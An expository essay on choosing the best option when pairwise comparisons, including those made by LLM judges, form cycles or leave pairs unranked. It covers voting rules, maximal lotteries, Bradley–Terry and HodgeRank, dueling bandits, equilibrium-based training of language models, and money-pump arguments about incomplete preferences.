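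A single wrong verdict can put every option in the top cycle. Suppose a comparator ranks 1,000 options perfectly, except that the worst option beats the best. Those two options form a cycle with each of the other 998, so only 0.0006% of trios form cycles. Yet a scan could return any of the 1,000 options, depending on the order in which it considers them.

In a random order, the mistake matters if the best option comes before the worst, which happens half the time. The worst option then replaces the best, but the next option replaces the worst, and the scan returns the best of the remaining options, which is usually still good. The scan returns an option outside the top 100 only about 1% of the time, mostly when the worst option comes near the end of the list.

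The average rate can also mislead because a search doesn't compare options at random. Late in a knockout or a local search, most comparisons are between options of similar quality. GPT-4-Turbo's comparisons formed cycles about twice as often when the options were similar in quality as when they were very different. But cycles aren't always more common near the top. Xu and colleagues cite research on games that found the most cycles among strategies of middling strength and fewer among the best.

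The order of presentation can affect a scan systematically, because a program will probably list the held option first every time. Mazeika and colleagues found that when preferences were weak, GPT-4o tended to pick the first option and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second. GPT-4o would therefore favor the held option, as in Rubinstein and Salant's example of the tenant, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet would favor the new one. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each new option could then replace a slightly better one, so the held option could get worse as the scan goes on.

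A search can guard against this by asking each question in both orders and switching only if the newcomer wins both times. Suppose the judge has a score *u* and adds a fixed bonus *δ* to whichever option is in the favoured position. An option then wins in both orders exactly when its score is higher by more than *δ*. This relation is Luce's semiorder, so a scan will return a maximal option. Asking in both orders doubles the number of questions, and it doesn't remove every cycle with real judges. Xu and colleagues found some cycles among verdicts that were the same in both orders.

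Xu, Mazeika, Wasson, Chawla and their colleagues all measured consistency on fixed sets of questions and did not test what a long search would return. Their results apply only to the models they used, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo are now several generations old. Anyone planning a long search could get more direct evidence by running it several times with the list in different random orders. A consistent comparator without ties would return the same option every time. If the winners differ, comparing each pair of them in both orders will help show whether they are close to equal or the result depends on the order of the list.

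## Choosing when the comparisons contain cycles

A scan of the four plans can return any of them, including D, which is worse than A on every criterion. A searcher can avoid this by making all six comparisons first and then applying a rule to the results. Most of these rules come from the study of voting. They give different results for the four plans, and none satisfies every form of consistency.

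### Counting wins and adding up ranks

Copeland's rule picks the option that beats the most others. For example, if A beats C and D, B beats A and D, C beats B, and D beats C, then A and B tie with two wins each. If one option beats every other (a Condorcet winner), Copeland's rule picks it, because no other option can win every comparison.

The tie is odd, since B beats A. If the searcher keeps A and B as a shortlist and applies the rule again, B wins. Copeland's rule may therefore reject an option it has just selected, even though only the losers have been removed. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, shows this with four options that have the same pattern of verdicts.

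On each criterion, Borda's rule gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. A gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points, B gets 3 + 0 + 2 = 5, C gets 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 and D gets 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so A wins. With a noisy comparator, an option's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent.

Borda's rule can reject a Condorcet winner. Suppose three of five readers rank three novels X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by three votes to two, but X gets six points and Y gets seven. Y wins because no reader ranks it last.

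Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the result under either rule. Without D, which is a slightly worse copy of A, the other three plans each have one win and three Borda points, so they tie under both rules. Adding D makes A the outright winner under Borda's rule and puts A and B ahead of C under Copeland's. An architect who wanted plan A to win under Borda's rule could therefore submit D alongside it.

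### Finding the closest ranking

Another approach is to look for the ranking that conflicts with the fewest comparisons. The order B, A, D, C reverses only one of the six verdicts, C over B, and every other order reverses more. A, C and B form one cycle, and D, C and B form another. C over B is the only verdict in both cycles, so it is the only one whose reversal breaks both.

Slater's rule chooses the order that reverses the fewest verdicts. Kemeny's rule is a weighted version that adds up, over all pairs, the number of criteria that disagree with the order. The order B, A, D, C also has the lowest possible total under Kemeny's rule, six, so both rules pick B.

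Near-copies can change the winner under these rules too. Without D, an inferior copy of A, all three plans tie for first place under Kemeny's rule, because the orders B, A, C; A, C, B; and C, B, A each reverse one verdict. With D present, putting A first requires reversing at least two verdicts, B over A and one from the cycle that B, D and C form. Putting C first requires reversing both A over C and D over C. Adding D therefore makes B the winner under Kemeny's rule, although it makes A the winner under Borda's.

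Finding the best order is also hard. The number of possible orders grows from 24 for four options to about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20. According to Brandt and colleagues, deciding whether an option comes first in some best order under Slater's rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the list grows. The problem remains NP-hard even when the verdicts come from only 13 voters. Finding a nearly best order is easier, because reasonably fast methods can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest number of reversals.

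A search can also produce a ranking without storing any verdicts. Brandt and colleagues describe a table tennis club where the winner of each match stays at the table and a random other player challenges next. If the four plans were compared this way, in a scan that never ends, B would be the current winner 40% of the time in the long run, A 30%, C 20% and D 10%. A searcher could pick the plan that spends the most time as the winner, but one who stopped at a random moment would end up with D one time in ten.

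### Options that no other option covers

One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. A covers D because A beats both D and C, the only plan that D beats. The uncovered set contains every option that nothing covers. Here it consists of A, B and C, since only D is covered.

An equivalent test is whether an option can reach every other option through a chain of at most two victories. C passes because it beats B, which beats both A and D. D fails because its shortest chain to A takes three victories, going through C and then B.

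The uncovered set excludes options that are worse than another on every criterion, but the top cycle, which contains all four plans, does not. Brandt and colleagues report that a rule based only on majority verdicts is certain to avoid such options if and only if it always chooses from the uncovered set. So a searcher who sees the verdicts but not the criteria has good reason to choose from the uncovered set.

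The uncovered set often contains several options, and which ones it contains can depend on an option it excludes. Suppose a comparator gives the same six verdicts for reasons unrelated to the three criteria, and a fifth plan, E, beats A but loses to the others. D can now reach A in two victories, because D beats E and E beats A, so the uncovered set contains A, B, C and D. It excludes E, which B covers. If the searcher then discards E and applies the rule again, D drops out.

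### Maximal lotteries

If every option loses to some other, a searcher can still choose at random in a way that no option beats on average. Suppose two players each secretly pick a plan, and the player whose plan loses the comparison pays the other one point. The table shows what the first player wins:

| First player's plan | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
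| B | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| A, B or C, with a chance of one third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1/3 |

The lottery in the last row ties on average with A, B and C and beats D on average. Since it does not lose on average to any single plan, it does not lose on average to any random choice among the plans either. It is therefore a maximal lottery, and two players who both use it are in equilibrium because neither can gain by switching.

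No other lottery has this property. A lottery that gave D any chance would lose on average to the lottery in the table. A lottery over only A, B and C would have the property only if it did not lose on average to any of the three. To avoid losing to A, it must make B at least as likely as C. To avoid losing to B, it must make C at least as likely as A. To avoid losing to C, it must make A at least as likely as B, so all three must be equally likely.

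A maximal lottery always exists because the game is zero-sum (one player wins what the other loses), and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium. A computer can find a maximal lottery quickly by linear programming. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it a probability of 1.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, identify two properties that only this rule has together. Population-consistency requires that if two groups of voters would each accept a lottery, the combined group must accept it too. Composition-consistency requires that near-copies like A and D together get the chance that one of them would get alone, and that they divide it as they would if they were the only options. In the example, A and D together get one third, and A gets all of it because it beats D.

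They prove that no rule can have both properties if it selects options without giving them probabilities and usually narrows the choice enough. Among rules that select lotteries, only maximal lotteries have both. Their proof uses the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends the result to the standard model, which has a finite number of individual voters.

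| Rule | Result for the four plans | Result without D | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A and B tie | A, B and C tie | A second application can change the result, and so can near-copies |
| Borda | A | A, B and C tie | It may reject a Condorcet winner, and near-copies can change the result |
| Kemeny | B | A, B and C tie | Near-copies can change the result, and finding it is hard |
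| Uncovered set | A, B and C | A, B and C | A second application can change the result |
| Maximal lottery | A, B or C, one third each | A, B or C, one third each | A definite answer |

If we remove options that a maximal lottery never picks, the lottery is still maximal for the shorter list. A lottery can have this property even when the comparisons form a cycle. Rubinstein and Salant showed that a procedure that always picks a single option can have a similar property only if it follows a complete and transitive ranking.

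But the guarantee holds only before the draw. If the lottery picks A, the searcher holds a plan that loses to B. Brandl and colleagues accept that people might object to a lottery for a presidential election, and suggest using it for recurring choices, such as where coworkers should have lunch. The probabilities can also represent shares, for example of a budget, but neither use applies to someone who will put up only one building.

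How often the rule needs to randomise depends on where the comparisons come from. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, with 15 voters and a standard model of political preferences, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% with 50. The lotteries included fewer than four options on average when the list had up to 30. The probabilities should not be read as ratings, because if a searcher always took the most probable option, winning more comparisons could stop an option from being chosen.

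### Scores that fit only some of the comparisons

No set of scores reproduces the verdicts on the four plans, but a searcher can still look for the scores that fit best. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option *i* a score *s*ᵢ and assumes that *i* beats *j* with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))).

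Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an option that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The searcher chooses the scores that make the observed results most likely.

If the three criteria count as three results for each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for A, 0.17 for B, −0.17 for C and −0.53 for D. Borda's rule gives the same order. With the best-fitting scores, the model's expected number of wins for each option equals the actual number. When every pair is compared equally often, an option with a higher score also has more expected wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by total wins.

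The fit looks precise but gets half of the verdicts wrong. It gives A a 59% chance of beating B, although B wins on two of the three criteria. It also wrongly predicts that B usually beats C and that C usually beats D. The order B, A, D, C gets only one verdict wrong, but it doesn't match the margins as well as the fit does.

HodgeRank (Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye, 2011) splits the margins into a part that comes from differences in score and a remainder, which shows how much of the data the scores leave out. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, an option's score is its total margin over the others, divided by the number of options. For example, A loses to B by one criterion, beats C by one and beats D by three, so its total margin is 3 and its score is 3/4. B scores 1/4, C −1/4 and D −3/4.

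| Comparison | Actual margin | Difference in score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| B over C | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| C over D | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| A over C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B over D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A over D | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The remainder is a pure cycle in which B beats A, A beats D, D beats C and C beats B, each by 1.5. The squares of the actual margins add up to 14. The scores account for 5 of this, or about 36%, and the cycle accounts for the other 9.

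A searcher who saw only the scores would conclude that A is the best plan. The remainder is a sign that the ranking could easily depend on which options and pairs the data include. Without D, the other three scores would all be zero, and the cycle would account for all the comparisons.

### Treating the comparator as a game

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes a way to train models with comparisons that still makes sense if the comparisons form cycles. Let *C*(*x*, *y*) be positive when *x* is better than *y* and negative when *y* is better, with *C*(*x*, *y*) = −*C*(*y*, *x*). Christiano treats *C* as the payoff of a zero-sum game and aims for its equilibrium, which is again the maximal lottery.

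If there is a score *V*, then *C*(*x*, *y*) can be *V*(*x*) − *V*(*y*). A player then does best by choosing an option with the highest score, whatever the opponent plays, so finding the equilibrium just means maximising *V*.

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed the same idea as a theory of individual preference in 1982. His skew-symmetric bilinear utility assigns a number *φ*(*x*, *y*) to each pair of options instead of to each option, with *φ*(*x*, *y*) = −*φ*(*y*, *x*). The agent prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q* if the average of *φ*(*x*, *y*) is positive when *x* is drawn from *p* and *y* is drawn independently from *q*. When *φ*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*), this average is the expected utility of *p* minus that of *q*, so standard expected utility theory is a special case.

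If *φ* can only be +1, 0 or −1, the agent prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better result. Someone choosing between two of Efron's dice does the same when they pick the one that will probably win. These preferences can form a cycle, but the lotteries over a finite set of options always include at least one that the agent does not rank below any other.

Christiano finds the equilibrium acceptable because it uses only options that cannot be "robustly improved upon". He argues that if *x* has positive probability in the equilibrium, then for any other option *y* there must be some *z* against which *x* does better than *y*. D fails this test because A does at least as well as D against every plan. A passes when compared with B because A beats C and B doesn't.

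The argument works if the comparator never declares a tie. If *y* did at least as well as *x* against everything, it would have to beat *x* itself, so it would beat the equilibrium on average, which is impossible. But Christiano also allows comparators that return 0 for a tie, and then the claim can fail. Suppose two soups tie with each other, and the first beats a third soup while the second ties with it. Always choosing the second soup is an equilibrium because nothing beats it, although the first does at least as well against every soup and better against the third.

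Christiano suggests two ways to reach the equilibrium. One is gradient ascent, which makes small changes to a model in the direction that most improves its results. The model supplies both options in each comparison, but training treats the second as fixed and adjusts the model to improve only the first. Adjusting it for both would achieve nothing, because a model's average result against itself is always zero. The other way is evolutionary search, in which a candidate's fitness is its average result against the current population. He says both methods reach the equilibrium "if they converge".

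Rock-paper-scissors shows why that condition matters. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and each move's share of the population grows or shrinks every round by its average result. If a move's average result is 0.25, its share grows by 25%. At equilibrium, each move has a one-third share.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 19% |
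| 4 | 20% | 62% | 18% |
| 7 | 6% | 37% | 57% |

Rock's lead helps paper, and then paper's lead helps scissors. The population also moves away from the equilibrium, where each share is one third and the product of the three shares is largest. The average results of the three moves always add up to zero, so the three growth factors average 1, and their product is less than 1 unless they are all equal. The product of the shares therefore falls every round.

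Smaller steps make the drift slower. With infinitely small steps, the product stays constant and the population circles the equilibrium forever without drifting. Over each full circle, every move's share averages exactly one third. A share returns to its starting value only if its growth rate averages zero over the circle. Rock's growth rate is the share of scissors minus the share of paper, so scissors and paper must have the same average share. The same reasoning for paper shows that rock and scissors also have equal average shares.

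Christiano's statement is therefore correct, but the methods he describes may never converge. The remedy is to use the average of the whole run. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) relies on a known result that when two copies of a suitable learning algorithm play against each other, their average play reaches an equilibrium. A developer who instead used the last version of the model might get the population from round 4, which loses to scissors 62% of the time and beats it only 20% of the time.

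The average is awkward to use with a large model, because averaging the parameters of many versions doesn't generally average their behaviour. The developer would have to store the versions and choose one at random for each task, or train a new model to imitate the mixture.

### What it costs to learn a winner

So far, the searcher has known which option in each pair usually wins, but with a noisy comparator, the searcher has to learn this. Researchers call this the dueling bandits problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In each round, the searcher picks two options, sees which one wins, and uses the result to decide what to compare next.

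A learner can be judged by how many comparisons it needs before it can name the winner, or by its regret, which is how much it gives up by using worse options along the way. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the most common definition, in which the regret for a round is the average amount by which the best option's probabilities of beating the two chosen options exceed 50%. If those probabilities are 70% and 60%, the regret is the average of 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.15. The regret is zero only if the learner compares the best option with itself (or with one that ties with it), which gives no new information.

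Most of this research assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. If the favored option in every pair wins each comparison with the same probability, 1/2 + *d*, *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) proves that finding the winner among *n* options takes at least on the order of (*n*/*d*²) log(1/*δ*) comparisons, where *δ* is the permitted chance of error. A method that knows *d* can match this up to a constant factor. A scan that repeats each comparison and takes the majority answer needs on the order of (*n*/*d*²) log(*n*/*δ*).

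Finding a Condorcet winner can take far fewer comparisons when the leads differ, as Saad, Thuot and Verzelen found in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026). Suppose the best option beats a rival only 51% of the time, but a third option beats that rival 90% of the time. Losing to either one rules out the rival as a Condorcet winner. The number of comparisons needed to settle a pair grows with one over the square of the lead, so showing that the rival loses to the best option takes about 1,600 times as many comparisons as showing that it loses to the third.

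The learner first has to find the third option, which also takes comparisons. Saad and colleagues give a method that balances the comparisons needed to find strong opponents against those needed to confirm that they win, and prove that it is optimal up to logarithmic factors. But ruling out rivals identifies the best option only if there is a Condorcet winner. Each of the four plans loses to another, so the same reasoning would rule out all of them.

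Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, warn that methods that assume a Condorcet winner may never reach a decision if no such winner exists. They note that there is regularly no Condorcet winner when search companies compare ways of ranking web pages. Their own methods look for a Copeland winner, which always exists, and assume only that no pair is exactly tied.

Earlier methods for finding Copeland winners had regret of the order of *K*² log *T* for *K* options and *T* rounds. If there are few Copeland winners and each loses only a few comparisons, one of the new methods reduces this to *K*² + *K* log *T*, and the other to *K* log *K* log *T*. With 200 options and ignoring constant factors, the first method's *K*² term is larger than its *K* log *T* term until about 10^87 rounds.

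A Borda winner also always exists, but learning which option it is can incur more regret. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, consider comparators whose results may change arbitrarily from round to round. If one option remains the Condorcet winner throughout, the lowest achievable regret is of the order of √(*KT*) for *K* options and *T* rounds. For Borda winners, no method can do better than the order of *K*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3). With ten options and a million rounds, these formulas give about 3,200 and 21,500. Regret is higher for Borda winners because estimating an option's Borda score requires testing it against all kinds of opponents, including bad ones, and every use of a bad option adds to the regret.

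Finding the Borda winner may be worth the extra effort. Akash and colleagues cite work suggesting that when the two winners differ, the Borda winner can reflect the underlying preferences better and is less sensitive to errors in the estimates.

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives a method whose regret relative to the current winner grows roughly as √(*ST*) when the Condorcet winner changes *S* times. The method does not require *S* in advance. Changes in the outcomes of comparisons between losing options do not count towards *S*, just as they do not affect the result of a scan.

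Dudík and colleagues instead aim for a maximal lottery, which they call a von Neumann winner. Their options are policies, or rules for what to do in each situation, such as which search results to show for a query. A maximal lottery's resistance to near-copies is especially useful here because a large set of policies can contain many that behave identically.

The simplest method runs two copies of a learning algorithm against each other, but it has to keep track of every policy separately. Two other methods use an ordinary classification algorithm to find the best policy for a given set of examples, so the data, memory and time they need grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies. Multiplying the number of policies by a thousand therefore increases these requirements by much less than a factor of a thousand.

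### Training language models towards an equilibrium

Christiano thought the most important use of his proposal would be learning from human feedback. A developer would train one model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, then use its predictions to train a second model to produce good outputs. Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this approach for language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

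Developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry score to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Munos and colleagues replace the score with a model that takes two responses and predicts which one a person would choose. They then train the language model towards a policy whose responses no other policy would beat on average.

They deal with the circling by penalising moves away from the original model. During training, the model plays against a mixture of its current and original versions, which pulls it back towards the original. They prove that in a simplified setting the last version of the model converges, so the developer doesn't need an average over the whole run. In rock-paper-scissors, a pull towards equal shares would make the spiral turn inwards, provided the steps were small enough. But if the original model favoured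 rock, training would settle at a compromise between that model and the true equilibrium.

Score-based training can give a different result from the equilibrium even when there are no cycles. Suppose the five readers who compared the three novels now judge three responses to the same question. If every pair is compared equally often, Y gets the highest Bradley–Terry score because it has the most wins. The equilibrium is X, which beats Y three times out of five. Without Z in the data, X would also get the highest score, so the result of training depends on Z, even though every reader prefers Y to Z.

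This doesn't settle which training method is better. Two of the five readers rank X last, and if they dislike it strongly, Y may be the better response, but neither method measures how strongly people feel. The equilibrium has the advantage that its result doesn't depend on how often weak alternatives appear in the data, as long as the preference model predicts each pair accurately.

The largest language models produce few cycles, which suggests that the choice matters less when one capable judge makes all the comparisons. Equilibrium training is more useful when the comparisons come from many people who disagree, or when they are between good responses of similar quality.

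None of the studies that measured those rates trained a model in both ways. A higher win rate for equilibrium training would also be hard to interpret, because these methods usually collect new comparisons as the model improves, and that could help score-based training just as much. A fair test would give both methods the same starting model and the same supply of new comparisons, and would report results separately for questions on which the judges' preferences form cycles. If equilibrium training does better because it handles cycles, its advantage should be largest on those questions.

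## Options that cannot be ranked against each other

The rules for handling cycles require every pair to be either ranked or tied. Some comparators leave some pairs unranked, and a search can then give a poor result even if the preferences contain no cycle.

### Telling an unranked pair from a tie

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), imagines an agent who can have either a Fabergé egg or a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. We can check whether the two tie by slightly improving one of them, which philosophers call the small-improvement test. Two pots of ten dollars tie, so adding a dollar to one makes it the better choice. But the agent may still prefer neither the egg nor the album after a dollar is added to the egg, in which case the two are unranked.

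The test assumes that ties are transitive, but the coffee drinker's ties are not. She prefers an unsweetened cup to one with 120 grains of sugar, and a 60-grain cup ties with both. Removing all the sugar from the 120-grain cup therefore improves it without breaking its tie with the 60-grain cup, just as the extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. The reasons differ, because the drinker can't taste a difference of 60 grains, whereas the album's owner can easily see how it differs from an egg.

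According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), the statistician Leonard Savage discussed how hard it is to distinguish indifference from incompleteness, and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete because two options can't each be preferred to the other, but it need not be transitive. The egg plus a dollar is not preferred to the album, and the album is not preferred to the egg alone. Transitivity would require that the egg plus a dollar is not preferred to the egg alone, but it is. Treating every unranked pair as a tie therefore makes the relation complete but no longer guarantees that it is transitive.

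Philosophers disagree about whether options that can't be ranked can still be compared. Some say they can't, because no common standard covers both. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good, a relation she calls parity. Her argument starts with a great composer and a hopeless sculptor, who are comparable because the composer is clearly the better artist. We then replace the sculptor with a slightly better one, again and again, until the sculptor is great too. If no small improvement can make a comparable pair incomparable, the two great artists must also be comparable. Critics distrust arguments of this form, since similar reasoning seems to show that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains we remove.

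A third view is that the agent hasn't decided. *Constructive Decision Theory* gives unclear properties, lack of time and the effort of working out the answer as possible reasons. A sceptic could say instead that the agent has a complete ranking but reports it with random errors. Against this, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reports that people's answers also shift systematically with how the options are presented. This counts against purely random errors, although presentation could also distort a complete ranking. A searcher deciding whether to keep thinking needs to distinguish indecision from incomparability, because more time may help only with indecision.

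### Searching with several unbeaten options

Unranked pairs arise naturally when a searcher has several criteria and refuses to trade them off. Suppose a tenant prefers one flat to another only if it is at least as good on both rent and commute, and better on at least one:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute | Flats that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £900 | 50 minutes | None |
| 2 | £1,000 | 35 minutes | None |
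| 3 | £1,100 | 55 minutes | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | £1,300 | 20 minutes | None |

Three of the four flats are maximal, meaning the tenant prefers no other flat to them. Because the tenant's strict preference is transitive, a scan that keeps its current option when a pair is unranked will return one of these three. The result depends on the order of the flats, and the scan returns flat 4 only if flat 4 comes first.

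The number of maximal options grows quickly with the number of criteria. Suppose there are 1,000 options and two unrelated criteria without ties. If we list the options from best to worst on the first criterion, an option is maximal only if it beats every option before it on the second. The tenth option has a 1 in 10 chance of this, and the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of maximal options is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. With three criteria it is about 29, and with five about 157. Finding the options that nothing beats on every criterion may still leave many to choose from.

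### Several scores that must all agree

A single score can't represent an unranked pair, but a set of scores can, if one option counts as at least as good as another only when every score agrees. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album:

| Score | A | A− | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A is higher than A− on both scores, but B is above both options on one score and below both on the other, so B is unranked against A and A−. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) cites a theorem of Evren and Ok that any transitive and continuous preference relation has such a set of scores. Continuous roughly means that the relation has no sudden jumps.

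Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a similar result for lotteries in 2004. It applies when the comparisons are transitive and continuous and satisfy Independence, which means that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better. Then there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high on every function in the set.

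Suppose one function counts apples and the other counts oranges. A coin toss between three apples and three oranges gives an average of 1.5 of each, so the agent prefers the toss to having one of each for certain. But the agent doesn't prefer either possible result, three apples or three oranges, to having one of each. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom, called Negative Dominance, that forbids such preferences. It proves that the axiom conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, and it gives up Independence in response.

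Wentworth interprets the set of scores as a committee in *Why Subagents?* (2019). Each member has one score, and the committee makes a change only if nobody vetoes it. In a committee of two, if one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms, they will keep whichever they already have, but they will exchange either for a pizza with both. For a finite set of options, a finite committee is always enough. The smallest number of members that works is called the order dimension of the preferences. This number is two for the egg and the album.

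Wentworth takes "no preference" to mean that the committee wants to keep what it has, whereas an indifferent member would swap back and forth for free. He compares the committee to a financial market, where traders exchange goods when nobody loses by it but never decide to redistribute wealth among themselves. The market therefore has no preference between two distributions of wealth, even though every trader has a complete ranking.

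### How an agent can lose a dollar

Suppose a scan switches to any new option that is not worse than the one it holds, and it goes through A, B and A− in that order. It switches from A to B because the two are unranked, then from B to A− for the same reason, so it returns A− even though it held A earlier. This is the only one of the six possible orders that returns A−. A scan that keeps the held option when a pair is unranked never returns A− in any order.

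Chang suggested a money pump with the same structure in 1997. The owner of the egg swaps it for the album, then gives up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. The stamp collector with cyclic preferences wants every swap she makes, but the egg's owner has no preference for either swap and could refuse both. The owner can therefore lose the dollar without acting against these preferences, but could also avoid the loss.

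One defence is to leave a default option only for something preferred to it. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes this rule as the inertia condition of the economist Truman Bewley. The economist Michael Mandler studied the same behaviour as status quo maintenance. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* credits him with pointing out that people whose preferences are transitive but incomplete may cycle among options when they have to choose.

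Suppose an agent swaps only for something it strictly prefers. It keeps A− when offered B, keeps B when offered A, and takes A in exchange for A−. These choices form a cycle (A− over B, B over A, A over A−) only if refusing a swap counts as preferring the option kept. Strict preference is transitive, so no series of offers can lead the agent from A to A−.

Keeping the current option can also mean missing a gain. Let A+ be the egg plus a dollar, and suppose the owner of A can get it only by swapping A for B and then B for A+. An agent who never accepts an unranked option will refuse the first swap and keep A. A local search has the same problem if B is the only route from A to A+. A scan avoids this because it compares A+ with A directly.

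### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes a policy that lets an agent swap between unranked options as long as it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent may swap A for B, but it must then refuse A−, which is worse than A.

The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that strict preference is transitive and the agent can foresee both the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy could conflict with its preferences only if the agent preferred B to C and the policy ruled out B for being worse than A. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen this and taken A in the first place.

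The agent has to remember the options it has turned down, except those that are worse than another it remembers. If it has turned down both A and A−, remembering A is enough, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A. With many criteria, the list may still be long. A scan that follows this policy will return a maximal option even if it switches to newcomers that can't be ranked against its current option. But a scan that keeps its current option in those cases has the same guarantee without remembering rejected options, so the extra memory has no benefit in a simple search.

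The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. According to Thornley, he holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Someone choosing between B and A− can therefore rationally take A−, whether or not A was available earlier. The loss must then come from an irrational first swap, and Gustafsson uses this conclusion to build a pump that forces a loss on anyone with incomplete preferences.

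Thornley replies that he is asking what advanced artificial agents will do, not what rationality requires. An agent could be disposed to take its past into account, and it would have a reason to, since the policy protects it without making it act against its preferences. This seems right as a claim about possible agents. Someone who thinks the past should make no difference can still call such an agent irrational, even though it loses no money.

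### Comparing whole plans

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalises this defence with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The rule applies to plans, which specify what the agent will do in every situation that might arise. The agent may choose any plan that is acceptable now and that no other plan beat at an earlier stage. For the egg and the album, the plan of keeping A beats the plan that ends with A− at the start, so the rule still excludes A− after the agent has swapped A for B.

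Petersen assumes only Suzumura's condition, under which some complete ranking keeps all of the agent's strict preferences and ties. An agent that meets this condition cannot be forced into a loss when it knows what each choice will lead to, even if it never looks ahead. With the new rule, an agent that plans ahead also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. If it can go from A through B to A+, it will not keep A, because A+ is better. It will swap A for B and may then stop there or go on to A+, since B and A+ are unranked.

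The result also covers uncertainty. If the agent makes a fresh plan at each step, Petersen has to assume that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen doesn't need this assumption for an agent that reasons backwards from the end of the plan.

### The case for completing the preferences

Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdraw the claim that a committee with vetoes need not do worse than it could. They imagine themselves choosing pizza together, with these utilities:

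| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could both gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of these vetoes.

For example, suppose that over 400 dinners John and David start with mushroom 100 times and are offered anchovy, and start with anchovy 300 times and are offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, they always keep the pizza they started with. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one third, all 100 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and, on average, 100 of the 300 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. On average, they still eat anchovy 300 times, but they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom at the other 100 dinners, and both prefer pepperoni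 to mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an improvement like this is available whenever one option beats another and a third is unranked against both, as with A, A− and B. Without that pattern, a single score can represent the preferences. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent has a reason to complete them. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a full proof. It may fail if the members disagree about which offers are likely, and it doesn't cover cases where one of the offers has no chance of occurring.

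In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the argument works only against an agent that vetoes unranked swaps without looking ahead. He suggests the Caprice Rule, under which an agent rejects a series of trades if another available series leads to a result that is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, and chooses freely among the rest. If the committee knows that it can go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, it will not stay with mushroom. If it doesn't know this, it won't notice that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. A designer who knew which offers were likely could still have a reason to complete the committee's preferences.

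Wentworth answers that real agents look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley extends the rule to this case by having the agent assign probabilities to future offers and compare the resulting lotteries. Petersen's results also allow for chance events.

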